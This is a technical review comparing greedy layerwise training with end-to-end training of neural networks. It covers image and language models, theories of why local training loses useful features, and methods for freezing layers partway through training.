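They trained plain convolutional networks with four or eight layers on CIFAR-10, without labels. The standard four-layer network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels (separate maps of features) in its successive layers. They multiplied these numbers by factors from 0.25 to 32, or up to 16 for the eight-layer network. Their main loss was Barlow Twins, which Siddiqui and colleagues had also used. The trainer makes two versions of each image by random cropping, flipping and recolouring, and the network computes a list of features for both. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation across a batch between feature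 i of one version and feature j of the other, the loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is small when each feature responds the same way to both versions of an image. The second is small when different features carry different information. λ sets the balance between the two.

End-to-end training ran for 1,000 passes through the data. Greedy training divided the same total among the layers, so each layer of the four-layer network got 250 passes. Mansur and Zylberberg tuned the learning rate and other settings for the end-to-end networks only, which, if anything, should have favoured end-to-end training. To score a finished network, they classified each test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar representations.

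Widening helped greedy training far more. Going from standard width to 32 times that width raised the final accuracy of greedy four-layer networks by 14.8 points, against 8.0 for end-to-end ones. In eight-layer networks, going to 16 times the standard width added 12.0 points under greedy training and 0.07 under end-to-end training. The figures for individual four-layer networks show how the order changed:

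| Width | End to end | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| 4 times | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| 16 times | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| 32 times | 75.4% | 78.3% |

At 32 times the standard width, greedy training beat end-to-end training in all three runs with different random seeds, but much of this reversal came from end-to-end training getting worse. In the run that Mansur and Zylberberg describe in detail, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.4% after 260 passes and then declined to 75.4%, while the greedy network peaked at 78.3% and stayed near that level. The late decline therefore accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.9 points between them. Gradually lowering the learning rate raised the end-to-end result to 77.1%, still 1.2 points behind greedy training. With this schedule, end-to-end networks of half the width reached 77.9%, so the difference is about 0.4 points when each method uses its best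 width.

The widest end-to-end networks also reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than the greedy ones, but their classification accuracy was lower. Past a certain point, reducing the loss no longer improved classification. Greedy training may have led to higher accuracy partly because it reduced the loss less.

The reversal did not appear in every experiment. In the widest eight-layer networks, end-to-end training still reached a higher peak accuracy. With SimCLR, a different label-free loss, end-to-end training kept a small lead even at 32 times the standard width, with 76.2% against 75.9%. The reversal did appear on CIFAR-100. The SimCLR and CIFAR-100 experiments used one seed each. Widening a network also adds many weights. The number in most layers grows with the square of the width, so a network 32 times as wide has roughly 1,000 times as many.

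### Language models

Language models allow a more direct test because their training loss is itself a standard measure of how well they predict text. Moon and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million and 400 million weights on educational web pages. The models had 12 or 24 layers, divided into two or four equal blocks with no gradients passing between them. The end-to-end models had the same architecture and trained on the same amount of text.

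The loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). A loss 0.1 nats higher means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average. The end-to-end models reached 2.771 nats at the smaller size and 2.418 at the larger. The table shows how much higher the loss was under greedy training, for three kinds of auxiliary head.

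| Auxiliary head | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
| The same, plus a transformer layer | +0.028 | +0.078 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| Transformer head, with the first block also predicting two tokens ahead | +0.017 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.062 |

Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap in every case. For comparison, the larger end-to-end model, which also trained on more text, had a loss 0.353 nats lower than the smaller one. At the larger size, the gap for the best four-block result was a little under a fifth of that difference.

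The evidence that greedy training improves with scale is thin. With four blocks, the gap was smaller in the larger model for all three heads, but one of the reductions was only 0.003 nats. With two blocks, two of the three gaps grew. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards.

Adding a transformer layer to the head closed between 22% and 41% of the gap, much as deeper heads had helped on ImageNet. Moon and colleagues also tracked the local loss of each block in the four-block models and found that the four curves nearly coincided. The first block and its head predicted the next token almost as well as the whole stack did. The better head lowered all the curves but did not separate them, so each later block still added little. Moon and colleagues call this pattern representation myopia, in which each block learns to predict the next token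 by itself and does little to prepare features for the blocks above.

In the greedy ImageNet network, by contrast, accuracy climbed steeply from layer to layer. One possible reason for the difference is that a single convolutional layer with a linear head can do only a little of the task, which leaves most of it to later layers. The first block of a four-block language model has three or six transformer layers and can do much more. Moon and colleagues also note that the curves do not prove that the early blocks discarded information, since later blocks might have failed to use information that was still there.

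Moon and colleagues then trained the blocks' heads to predict the token after next as well as the next token. Adding this target at the first boundary lowered the loss in the four-block models by 0.004 nats at the smaller size and 0.013 at the larger. When every auxiliary head had the extra target, the result was worse than with no extra target, with gaps of 0.082 and 0.086 nats. They suggest that information about later tokens is useful when many layers remain to use it, but that near the output too few layers remain and the harder target competes with predicting the next token.

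The label-free approach that had worked for images failed here, because a block could lower its local loss in ways that didn't help the rest of the network. Moon and colleagues followed Greedy InfoMax and trained the first block of a two-block model to recognise its own future activations among alternatives. The block did this by encoding each token's position, and the model hardly learned to predict text, ending with a loss of 7.33. They then drew the alternatives from the same position in other documents and added the usual next-token loss. The block now identified the position together with the document, which still didn't require predicting anything about the coming text. The gap from end-to-end training was 0.154 nats, larger than when the same model was divided into four blocks with the simplest head.

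Most configurations ran only once. Two runs with identical settings differed by about 0.003 nats, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gaps between greedy and end-to-end training are well above that. By the same standard, the extra target clearly helps the larger model but may not help the smaller one.

The main benefit of greedy training is lower memory use. If each of four blocks of the larger model runs on its own processor, peak memory per processor falls from 29.2 to between 14.5 and 15.8 gibibytes. Memory stays above a quarter of the original because every block needs a head that scores the full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Traffic between processors halves because blocks send activations forward but no gradients back. However, with four blocks and transformer heads, the heads add 39% to the training computation of the larger model and 78% to that of the smaller one. The comparisons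 use the same amount of text for both methods and do not adjust for this extra computation. If end-to-end training used as much computation as greedy training, it could process more text and would probably have a larger lead.

Earlier results on much smaller models show a similar pattern. Moon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Michael Laskin and others of a four-layer transformer with 6 million weights. The transformer's best loss was 3.62 when trained end to end, 3.73 when trained as two separate blocks, and 3.76 when every layer was trained separately.

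Two other methods from 2026 apply local training to language models, but neither can be used to measure the same gap. As Moon and colleagues describe it, DiffusionBlocks treats the layers as successive steps in removing noise from a signal and trains each block on its own denoising task. The resulting model does not assign probabilities to text in the usual way, so its loss cannot be compared with an ordinary model's. LoPT starts from a model already trained end to end. It trains the last block on a new task while the lower blocks learn to reconstruct the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The embeddings must already carry meaning, so this method would not work from random starting weights.

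### The measured gaps

The table below compares greedy and end-to-end networks with the same architecture. Each separately trained layer counts as one block. The language-model rows use the best auxiliary head and give the loss in nats (lower is better). The other rows give accuracy.

| Task and network | Blocks | End to end | Greedy | Greedy result compared with end to end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
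| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 8 | 67.9% | 67.6% | 0.3 points worse | Belilovsky and colleagues, one layer at a time |
| ImageNet, VGG-13 | 10 | 66.6% | 64.4% | 2.2 points worse | Belilovsky and colleagues, simultaneous |
| ImageNet, VGG-13 | 4 | 66.6% | 67.8% | 1.2 points better | Belilovsky and colleagues, simultaneous |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 2 | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.1 points better | Belilovsky and colleagues, simultaneous |
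| CIFAR-10, eight-layer VGG-style network | 8 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0.4 points better | Nøkland and Eidnes |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13 | 72.9% | 69.8% | 3.2 points worse | Lyu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 75.6% | 72.0% | 3.6 points worse | Lyu and colleagues |
| STL-10 without labels, ResNet-50 | 3 | 80.5% | 81.9% | 1.4 points better, within the spread of runs | Löwe and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 without labels, standard width | 4 | 67.7% | 63.6% | 4.1 points worse | Mansur and Zylberberg |
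| CIFAR-10 without labels, 32 times the width | 4 | 75.4% | 78.3% | 2.9 points better | Mansur and Zylberberg |
| Language model, 125M weights | 2 | 2.771 | 2.788 | 0.017 nats worse | Moon and colleagues |
| Language model, 125M weights | 4 | 2.771 | 2.845 | 0.074 nats worse | Moon and colleagues |
| Language model, 400M weights | 2 | 2.418 | 2.445 | 0.027 nats worse | Moon and colleagues |
| Language model, 400M weights | 4 | 2.418 | 2.480 | 0.062 nats worse | Moon and colleagues |

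## Why do greedily trained layers learn worse features?

Greedy training tends to fall further behind end-to-end training as the number of separately trained blocks grows. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a greedily trained layer discards information that only later layers could have used. Another proposed explanation is that greedy training pushes the layer to fit parts of the task that later layers should handle, which distorts its features.

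### Discarding what later layers need

A made-up example shows how greedy training can lose information. Let x₁ and x₂ be fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1. The label y is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A third bit, x₃, equals the label 90% of the time. The first stage of the network can pass on only two of the three bits, and the trainer chooses the pair that gives a linear head the highest accuracy.

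| Bits passed on | Best accuracy of a linear head | Best accuracy of any later layers |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 75% | 100% |
| x₃ and one other bit | 90% | 90% |

A linear head using x₁ and x₂ can get only three of their four combinations right, because no straight line separates the cases where they match from the cases where they differ. It can reach 90% accuracy by copying x₃. Greedy training therefore keeps x₃ and drops either x₁ or x₂. The remaining one is useless without the other, so no later layer can exceed 90%. Joint training can reach 100% by passing on x₁ and x₂ and computing the XOR in the second stage.

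Either of two changes removes the loss. A head with a hidden layer can compute XOR, so it scores 100% from x₁ and x₂, and the trainer keeps them. If the first stage instead has room for all three bits, it doesn't have to drop any. A linear head then reaches only 92.5%, but a later layer can still compute the XOR. This fits the earlier experiments, in which deeper heads and wider layers both helped greedy training.

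The general rule behind the example is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. In a plain chain, where each representation Z₁, Z₂, … depends only on the one before it,

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; Z₁) ≥ I(Y; Z₂) ≥ …

Here X is the input and Y the label. In the example, x₁ and x₂ together carry the full 1 bit of information about the label, while x₃ and one coin flip carry only about 0.53 bits. Once the first stage passes on only x₃ and one coin flip, later layers can have at most about 0.53 bits. A connection that carried the raw input past the first stage would remove this limit.

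The inequality covers all the information in a representation, however hard it is to extract. With a linear head, the local loss depends only on information that a linear classifier can use, so a layer can lower its loss while discarding information about the label. The inequality also holds for end-to-end training, but there the loss at the final output penalises an early layer for discarding information that later layers need.

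### Measuring the loss in image networks

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, looked for this loss in a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They split the network into equal blocks and gave each block its own linear classifier head. Test error was 7.4% with end-to-end training, 10.3% with two blocks and 24.6% with sixteen.

They then trained a new linear classifier on each layer's activations. After the first block or two, these classifiers did far better in the greedy networks than in the end-to-end network, but they hardly improved in later blocks. The end-to-end network's classifiers kept improving through the last layer and eventually overtook them.

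To estimate how much information each layer held, Wang and colleagues trained two more networks on its activations, one to rebuild the original image and the other, a convolutional network, to predict the label. In the end-to-end network, the image became gradually harder to rebuild with depth, but the label stayed just as easy to predict. In the greedy networks, both kinds of information fell sharply in the first few blocks. Wang and colleagues call this drop "information collapse".

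They repeated the test on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, where the task could be to name the digit, the background or the digit's position. End-to-end networks kept the information relevant to their task, while greedy ones usually lost some of it. These estimates depend on what the extra networks could extract, so a low score could also mean the information was still present but hard to use.

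Their remedy, InfoPro, rewards each block for keeping information about the image. The ideal objective would keep everything except nuisances, such as the weather in a picture of a car. Wang and colleagues could not compute that directly, so they derived an upper bound on it and minimised the bound instead. In practice, each block except the last minimises

λ₁ × (error in rebuilding the image) + λ₂ × (error in predicting the label)

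The label term is necessary because a block could rebuild the image perfectly by just copying it. In a sensitivity test with four blocks, a small λ₂ worked better for the first block and a larger one for the third.

InfoPro also uses a larger head, with one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones. The table separates the effects on test error. The last column shows results with a contrastive loss instead of the usual label loss. The contrastive loss pulls together the representations of images from the same category.

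| Blocks | Linear head | Larger head | Larger head and rebuilding | The same, with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 12.8% |

With sixteen blocks, the full method nearly halved the error. Most of that improvement, 8.4 points, came from the larger head, which gave each block a better stand-in for the layers above it. The rebuilding term contributed 2.0 points and the contrastive loss 1.5. The full method remained 5.4 points behind end-to-end training.

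On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues split a 152-layer residual network into only two blocks. Training with InfoPro gave an error of 21.5%, against 21.6% for end-to-end training, and used 41% less memory.

### Is it enough to keep more information?

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, tested more directly whether early layers had lost something useful. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, blocking gradients between residual blocks and giving each block its own linear head. It reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for end-to-end training. They then kept the early blocks, up to the point where linear classifiers stopped improving, and retrained everything above them end to end. Accuracy rose only to 90.8%. If the early blocks had preserved the information in a usable form, the retrained layers should have recovered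 much more of the gap.

Greedy networks also gained less from depth. Moving from VGG-11 to ResNet-50 raised end-to-end accuracy from 91.5% to 94.7%, but greedy accuracy rose only from 89.3% to 90.4% with the same kind of loss and the better of two head sizes.

Sakamoto and Sato constructed a small example of how a linear head can cause this. Points from one class lie at a distance of 3 from the origin, mostly to the right, and points from the other lie at a distance of 1, mostly to the left. Distance from the origin separates the classes perfectly, but a linear head can't use it and can at best separate left from right. The first layer's vertical weights don't help with that, so a penalty on large weights shrinks them to zero. The layer then flattens the plane onto a horizontal line, where points from different classes that were far apart can land in the same place.

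They also saw signs of this in a small convolutional network. Because mutual information is hard to estimate for large representations, they used another measure of statistical dependence, the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). With linear heads, the first layer's dependence on both the image and the label rose early in training and then fell, whereas with a two-layer head it kept rising, much as in end-to-end training.

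However, rewarding each layer for keeping information did not close the gap. Sakamoto and Sato added a term to every local loss that raised the layer's nHSIC with the image. Dependence on both the image and the label increased as intended, but test accuracy fell, and giving the term less weight did not help. This result is in tension with InfoPro's, though the two methods reward different things. InfoPro requires that a small decoder can rebuild the image, whereas a high nHSIC only requires a strong statistical dependence on it.

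Sakamoto and Sato's explanation is that end-to-end training gives layers different roles. In an 18-layer residual network, it made the middle layers depend less on the image and label, while layers near the output still depended strongly on the label. Greedy training solved much the same problem at every layer and reduced the dependence in all of them, including those near the output. Their added term raised the dependence just as uniformly. This pattern fits the difference in accuracy, but the experiments do not show that the pattern causes the difference.

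Lyu and colleagues did the reverse of InfoPro by adding a penalty to each local loss to lower the entropy (roughly, the total information) of the layer's representation. They chose this penalty because the layers' entropy rose at first and then fell in end-to-end training. Their method also improved on ordinary greedy training, so the amount of information a layer keeps can't be the whole explanation. It also matters which information the layer keeps and whether later layers can use it.

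### Fitting what later layers should handle

A layer can also learn the wrong features without losing information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, studied this in networks whose units square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. One of their examples is a network that has to learn

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The network starts from the squares x₁², x₂² and x₃². A lower layer can square sums of these, so it can produce terms up to the fourth power. An upper layer can square sums of the lower layer's outputs and the original squares, which it receives through skip connections. Ideally, the lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the upper layer would add x₃² to it, square the sum and multiply by 0.1.

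When the lower layer trains alone, it fits the entire target as closely as it can. Multiplying out the last part of the target gives terms such as 0.2x₁⁴x₃², which are too complex for the lower layer. But x₁²x₃² tends to be large for the same inputs, and the lower layer can produce that. It might therefore learn something like

(x₁² + √0.1 · x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

The feature that should depend only on x₁ now also depends on x₃. If the trainer freezes the lower layer now, the upper layer has to build on the distorted feature. The information about x₁ is still there, since x₃² is available separately, and a flexible enough layer could recover it by taking a square root and subtracting, but a layer that can only square sums can't.

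Under joint training, the upper layer starts to fit the complex part of the target, so less of that part remains in the error. The lower layer then gains less by including x₃, and its feature moves back towards x₁⁴, a process called backward feature correction.

Allen-Zhu and Li use a similar target to show how quickly the correction can work. If the complex part has a small weight α, the distortion in the lower layer starts at about α. The upper layer builds on these distorted features, but its part of the target is multiplied by α, so the error it leaves is only about α². The lower layer then has much less to overfit, and its distortion also shrinks to about α². This process repeats, so if α is 0.1, the distortion falls from about 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

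The same example reveals another problem, which is that a layer can fit its part of the target perfectly and still have the wrong features. For instance,

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)²

Two units that compute the terms on the right fit x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ exactly. But if the next layer needs x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ separately, no weighted sum of these two outputs will produce either one. Allen-Zhu and Li solve this by making the layer much wider, so that its units compute many different random mixtures of x₁² and x₂², which the next layer can combine into whatever it needs. This may partly explain why widening helped greedy networks so much on CIFAR-10.

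### What the theorem proves

Allen-Zhu and Li's main theorem is about joint training. It covers targets that are themselves networks of squaring layers, and it makes several assumptions:

- Each layer of the target contributes much less to the output than the layer below it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap.
- The target's layers get narrower with depth, and its weights do not stretch or shrink any direction too much.
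- Some connections skip layers.
- The inputs follow a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- The number of layers grows more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 2.6.

Under these conditions, a variant of gradient descent can learn the target to any desired error ε with data and computation polynomial in d/ε. It adds layers to the training one at a time but keeps training the lower layers.

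A supporting result describes the correction itself. Let αⱼ be the weight of layer j's contribution to the target. Once the first k layers fit the target with error ε, the average squared error of the features in a lower layer j is at most about

(αₖ₊₁² + ε²) / αⱼ²

Suppose the contributions of three successive layers have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. While only the lowest layer is training, the bound on its squared feature error is roughly 0.01. Once the next layer has learned its contribution, the bound falls to roughly 0.0001.

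Allen-Zhu and Li write that they do not believe layerwise training could learn these targets in polynomial time, but they do not prove it. They argue from examples like the polynomial above that errors in lower layers would persist and spread upwards. They do prove that some other methods need far more than polynomial resources, including all kernel methods, which learn a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

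Their argument also applies only to greedy training with simple heads. They count training with deep auxiliary heads as hierarchical learning, because several layers learn together. Belilovsky and colleagues' near-tie on ImageNet with deeper heads is therefore not a counterexample. In the polynomial example, a head with enough layers could fit the complex part of the target while the lower layer learned x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

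### Backward correction in image networks

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in ordinary image classifiers. They trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 passes through the data, until its filters stopped changing noticeably. They then trained all five convolutional layers together for 120 more passes, and the first layer's filters changed again and looked cleaner. Allen-Zhu and Li judged this by eye, and cleaner-looking filters aren't necessarily more useful.

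They also compared greedy and joint training of VGG-19 at every depth, using the same kind of linear head for both. Greedy training was already behind at the second layer. In moderately wide networks, it stopped improving after the third.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the damage more clearly. They trained the lowest nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 without the deeper layers. They then froze some or all of the nine and trained everything above the frozen part.

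| Layers frozen | Accuracy of the full network |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 only | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine layers lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, even though those nine had trained together and many trainable layers remained above them. Letting the upper six of the nine train again recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first layer needed little correction. In a separate run, Allen-Zhu and Li trained it alone and then froze it, which lowered the final accuracy by only 0.3 points.

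Small changes to the lower layers' weights were enough for good accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li trained all the layers together from random starting weights, then compared the lower layers' weights with those they had trained without the deeper layers. The average correlation was 0.93 to 0.97. However, the joint runs included a penalty that kept the lower layers' weights close to the earlier ones, so the result doesn't show that the changes would also be small without the penalty.

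### When greedy training provably works

Other theoretical work has found tasks that greedy training can learn. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, study artificial data. The generator replaces the label with a group of s symbols, then replaces each of those with another group of s, and so on for L rounds. Every symbol has m possible replacements, and no group can come from two different symbols. The network receives only the symbols from the last round and has to recover the label.

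Their algorithm trains one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer learns to predict the label from a single group of symbols, and its best prediction is the probability of each label given that group. Two groups that can replace the same symbol lead to the same probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same representation. The next layer can then treat them as one symbol and repeat the process one level up. The layer discards which of the two groups appeared, but this adds no information about the label once the symbol they replace is known.

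Ren and colleagues prove that this needs roughly mᴸ training examples, under mild conditions on the replacement rules. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a shallow network needs about m to the power sᴸ. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, these come to about 64 and 65,536 examples, ignoring other factors.

They also propose three general conditions that together are enough for greedy training to work:

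- The label is correlated with the low-level parts of the input, so a lower layer can learn something before the upper layers have learned anything.
- The lower layer does not overfit to parts of the target that belong higher up.
- Fitting the label gives the lower layer features that later layers can reuse.

In the three-bit example, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the label. According to Ren and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li's targets lack the second condition, and layerwise training cannot repair the resulting errors. But they don't claim the conditions are necessary, so their argument doesn't supply the missing lower bound either. They add that a trainer can sometimes prevent overfitting by limiting what each layer can compute. Together with the benefits of larger heads, this suggests combining simple layers with powerful heads.

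Later layers can sometimes fix errors without any change to the earlier ones. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) analyses tasks with many labels, where the harder labels depend on the easier ones. It shows that layers which already predict the easy labels correctly may not be accurate enough for the next layer to learn the harder ones. Training additional layers keeps reducing the loss on the easy labels until the harder ones become learnable, but this requires extra depth. Ren and colleagues point out that the method relies on receiving the correct intermediate results during training.

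*A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2018) had earlier proved a similar result for images and tested its algorithm on real images. The proof assumes that images form in stages, in which a coarse map of things like sky and grass becomes finer maps of edges and textures, and finally pixels. The algorithm groups similar small patches into clusters, trains two linear layers on top to predict the label, discards the upper one and repeats. Patches with the same meaning tend to appear in the same places in images with the same label, so training gives them similar representations.

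The proof relies on strong assumptions, such as that each kind of region has its own fixed set of possible patches, all equally likely, and that the label is easy to predict from the coarsest map. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that real images do not meet them. On CIFAR-10, a network with two greedily trained blocks and a three-layer classifier reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a standard convolutional network trained end to end and 64.5% for one with random convolutional weights. With a linear classifier instead, the gap between the greedy and end-to-end networks was larger, at 68.9% to 73.5%.

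## When can layers be frozen partway through training?

Progressive freezing trains all the layers together, then freezes them one by one. The early layers therefore receive corrections from the layers above, which never happens in greedy training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that freezing lower layers without this correction greatly reduced accuracy. Progressive freezing can avoid this drop if each layer has received most of its correction before it is frozen.

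### FreezeOut's schedule

FreezeOut, the method of Brock and colleagues, lowers each layer's learning rate along a cosine curve. If t is the fraction of training completed and tᵢ is the point at which layer i freezes, the layer's learning rate is

αᵢ(t) = ½ αᵢ(0) [1 + cos(πt / tᵢ)]

Layer i's learning rate starts at αᵢ(0), is half that when t is half of tᵢ, and reaches zero at tᵢ. The user picks the first layer's freezing time, and the others follow at equal intervals until the end of training. With five layers and a first freeze at 50%, the layers freeze at 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of training. A second version cubes these fractions, so the first four layers freeze earlier, at about 12%, 24%, 42% and 67%. Brock and colleagues also tried dividing each layer's starting rate by tᵢ, so that layers that freeze earlier take larger steps.

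They estimated the savings by assuming that a layer's backward pass takes as much computation as its forward pass. A frozen layer skips only the backward pass, so for five layers that each need the same amount of computation, the first schedule saves 12.5% of the total and the cubed one about 25%.

The results depended on the architecture. On DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, FreezeOut saved up to 20% of training time. The paper's summary reports a 3% loss of accuracy, but in the experiments test error rose by at most 3% in relative terms, which would turn an error of 25% into 25.75%. Wide residual networks trained 20% faster with no loss of accuracy. A VGG network, which has no skip connections, did not benefit. Brock and colleagues suggested that freezing may work because of skip connections, although they tested VGG with only one version of the schedule.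 All these experiments used the small CIFAR images.

For the residual networks, "FreezeOut" also compares its method with ordinary training for less time. A FreezeOut run of 100 passes through the data takes about as long as an ordinary run of 80, so freezing is worthwhile only if it gives higher accuracy than the shorter run.

### Do lower layers settle first?

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, offered evidence for freezing from the bottom up. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, measures how similar two representations are, such as those of one layer halfway through training and at the end:

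1. Run both versions of the layer on the same images and record each unit's activations.
2. In each version, find the combinations of units that account for 99% of the variation, and drop the rest as mostly noise.
3. Find the combination from each version that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next-best pair, and so on.
4. Average the correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. With m₁ and m₂ directions in the two versions, the similarity is ρ̄ = (1 / min(m₁, m₂)) Σᵢ ρᵢ.

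Suppose two units compute A and B early in training, and A + B and A − B at the end. Comparing the units individually would show a large change, but their SVCCA similarity would be 1, because each pair is a linear mixture of the other. The next layer could adapt to this change by adjusting its weights.

Throughout training, Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of two CIFAR-10 networks with that layer's final state. Lower layers generally approached their final representations first, although the very top layers were an exception. The researchers then froze the layers from the bottom up at equal intervals. This saved computation and slightly improved average accuracy on new images over ten runs.

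The order results partly from how it is measured, because a layer's activations depend on all the layers below it. An upper layer's representation will therefore usually keep changing while the lower layers are still learning. High similarity also does not prove that the remaining changes are unimportant. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that even small changes to the lower layers' weights can greatly affect accuracy.

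In *LayerLock*, Erdogan, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on a 16-layer network that learned to fill in hidden parts of videos. They froze the lowest 3, 6, 9 or 12 layers at different points in a 14,000-step run, continued training the rest, and compared the final loss with that of an unfrozen run. The fewer layers they froze, the earlier they could freeze them without raising the final loss much. This supports freezing from the bottom up, at least for this network and task.

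### How much does freezing save?

Freezing saves less computation than the number of frozen layers suggests. *SmartFRZ* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains that a frozen layer must still run forward because later layers need its output. The backward pass can always skip the gradients for a frozen layer's weights, but it can skip the gradients for its activations only if every earlier layer is frozen too, since trainable earlier layers need them.

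The software company MosaicML tested a schedule similar to FreezeOut's. Its documentation for the method, *Layer Freezing*, reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet processed images about 5% faster but lost 0.5–1% in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a smaller network's accuracy rose from 75.82% to 76.22% with a similar speedup, but MosaicML ran this test only once and warns against relying on it. The company concluded that it had no evidence of a better trade-off between quality and speed.

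Storing the frozen layers' outputs could also remove the forward pass through those layers, but *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* describes two problems. Image networks usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies, so a frozen layer does not receive the same input every time, and flipping a stored activation map does not always give the map that the flipped image would have produced. The outputs also need a lot of storage. In a ResNet-50, the output of the first residual block takes up 21.3 times as much space as the image.

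The paper addresses this by storing extra copies of the channels that flipping changes most, and compressing everything it stores. Fine-tuning (further training) an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 then took 49% less computation than with ordinary training, while accuracy fell only from 82.60% to 82.43%. But training was no faster, because decompressing the stored activations took longer than the skipped computation would have.

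### Choosing the moment automatically

A fixed schedule can freeze a layer too early on one task and later than necessary on another. *AutoFreeze* (2021) instead uses gradients to decide which layers to freeze as fine-tuning proceeds. It measures how much the size of each layer's accumulated gradient has changed since the last check, and freezes layers from the bottom up until it reaches one whose gradient is still changing too much.

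This rule works less well when training starts from random weights. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Egeria*, tried a gradient rule of this kind on a 56-layer residual network and lost about 1% in accuracy. Freezing groups of layers at set times, after 20 or 50 passes through CIFAR-10, cost nearly 2%. Their own system, Egeria, compares the network with a recent, compressed copy of itself:

1. Wait until the rapid early fall in the loss has slowed. No layer can freeze before then.
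2. Run the same batch of inputs through the network and the copy. For a given layer, record how similar each pair of inputs looks in each version.
3. Measure the difference between the two sets of similarities, which Wang and colleagues call the layer's plasticity.
4. If plasticity has stayed nearly level over several checks, freeze the layer and move on to the next one up.
5. If the learning rate later falls by a factor of ten, unfreeze everything and begin again.

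The last step is needed because a layer can stop changing temporarily. In the 56-layer network, the lowest layers stabilised, then started improving again after the learning rate dropped at pass 100. The same thing happened at pass 150. Freezing these layers permanently at pass 90 would have prevented both improvements.

Across seven image and language models, Egeria reached the same accuracy as ordinary training 19% to 43% sooner. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it did so 28% sooner. With the same reduction in training time, AutoFreeze lost 1.5% in accuracy and another freezing rule lost 2.6%.

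SmartFRZ trains a small network to decide when to freeze a layer. To create its training examples, Li and colleagues trained an image network twice. During the second run, they labelled a layer as ready to freeze once its similarity to the same layer from the finished first run stopped changing. The small network learned to predict these labels from the recent history of 1,024 of the layer's weights, so it can be applied to a new model without a fully trained copy of that model. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet, averaged over five runs.

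| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.89% | 780 minutes |
| Fixed schedule | 75.45% | 626 minutes |
| AutoFreeze | 74.06% | 682 minutes |
| SmartFRZ | 76.80% | 621 minutes |

SmartFRZ saved 20% of the time and lost 0.09 points, less than the variation between runs. The fixed schedule took about as long but lost 1.4 points. This suggests MosaicML's poor result came partly from the schedule. However, the main comparisons for both Egeria and SmartFRZ leave out an ordinary run shortened to take the same time, so they may overstate the benefit of freezing.

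Li and colleagues also found exceptions to the bottom-up order. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, layer 30 stabilised before layers 10 and 20. They attribute this to skip connections, which let some later layers behave like earlier ones. SmartFRZ can freeze such a layer early, but this saves less computation while layers below it are still training.

### Frozen layers as training targets

Freezing has another use in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from data without labels. Some video models predict a network's activations for hidden parts of a video. If the same network produces both the predictions and the targets, it can reduce its loss to zero by giving every input the same activations, a failure called collapse. The usual safeguard is to take the targets from a teacher network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the main network's.

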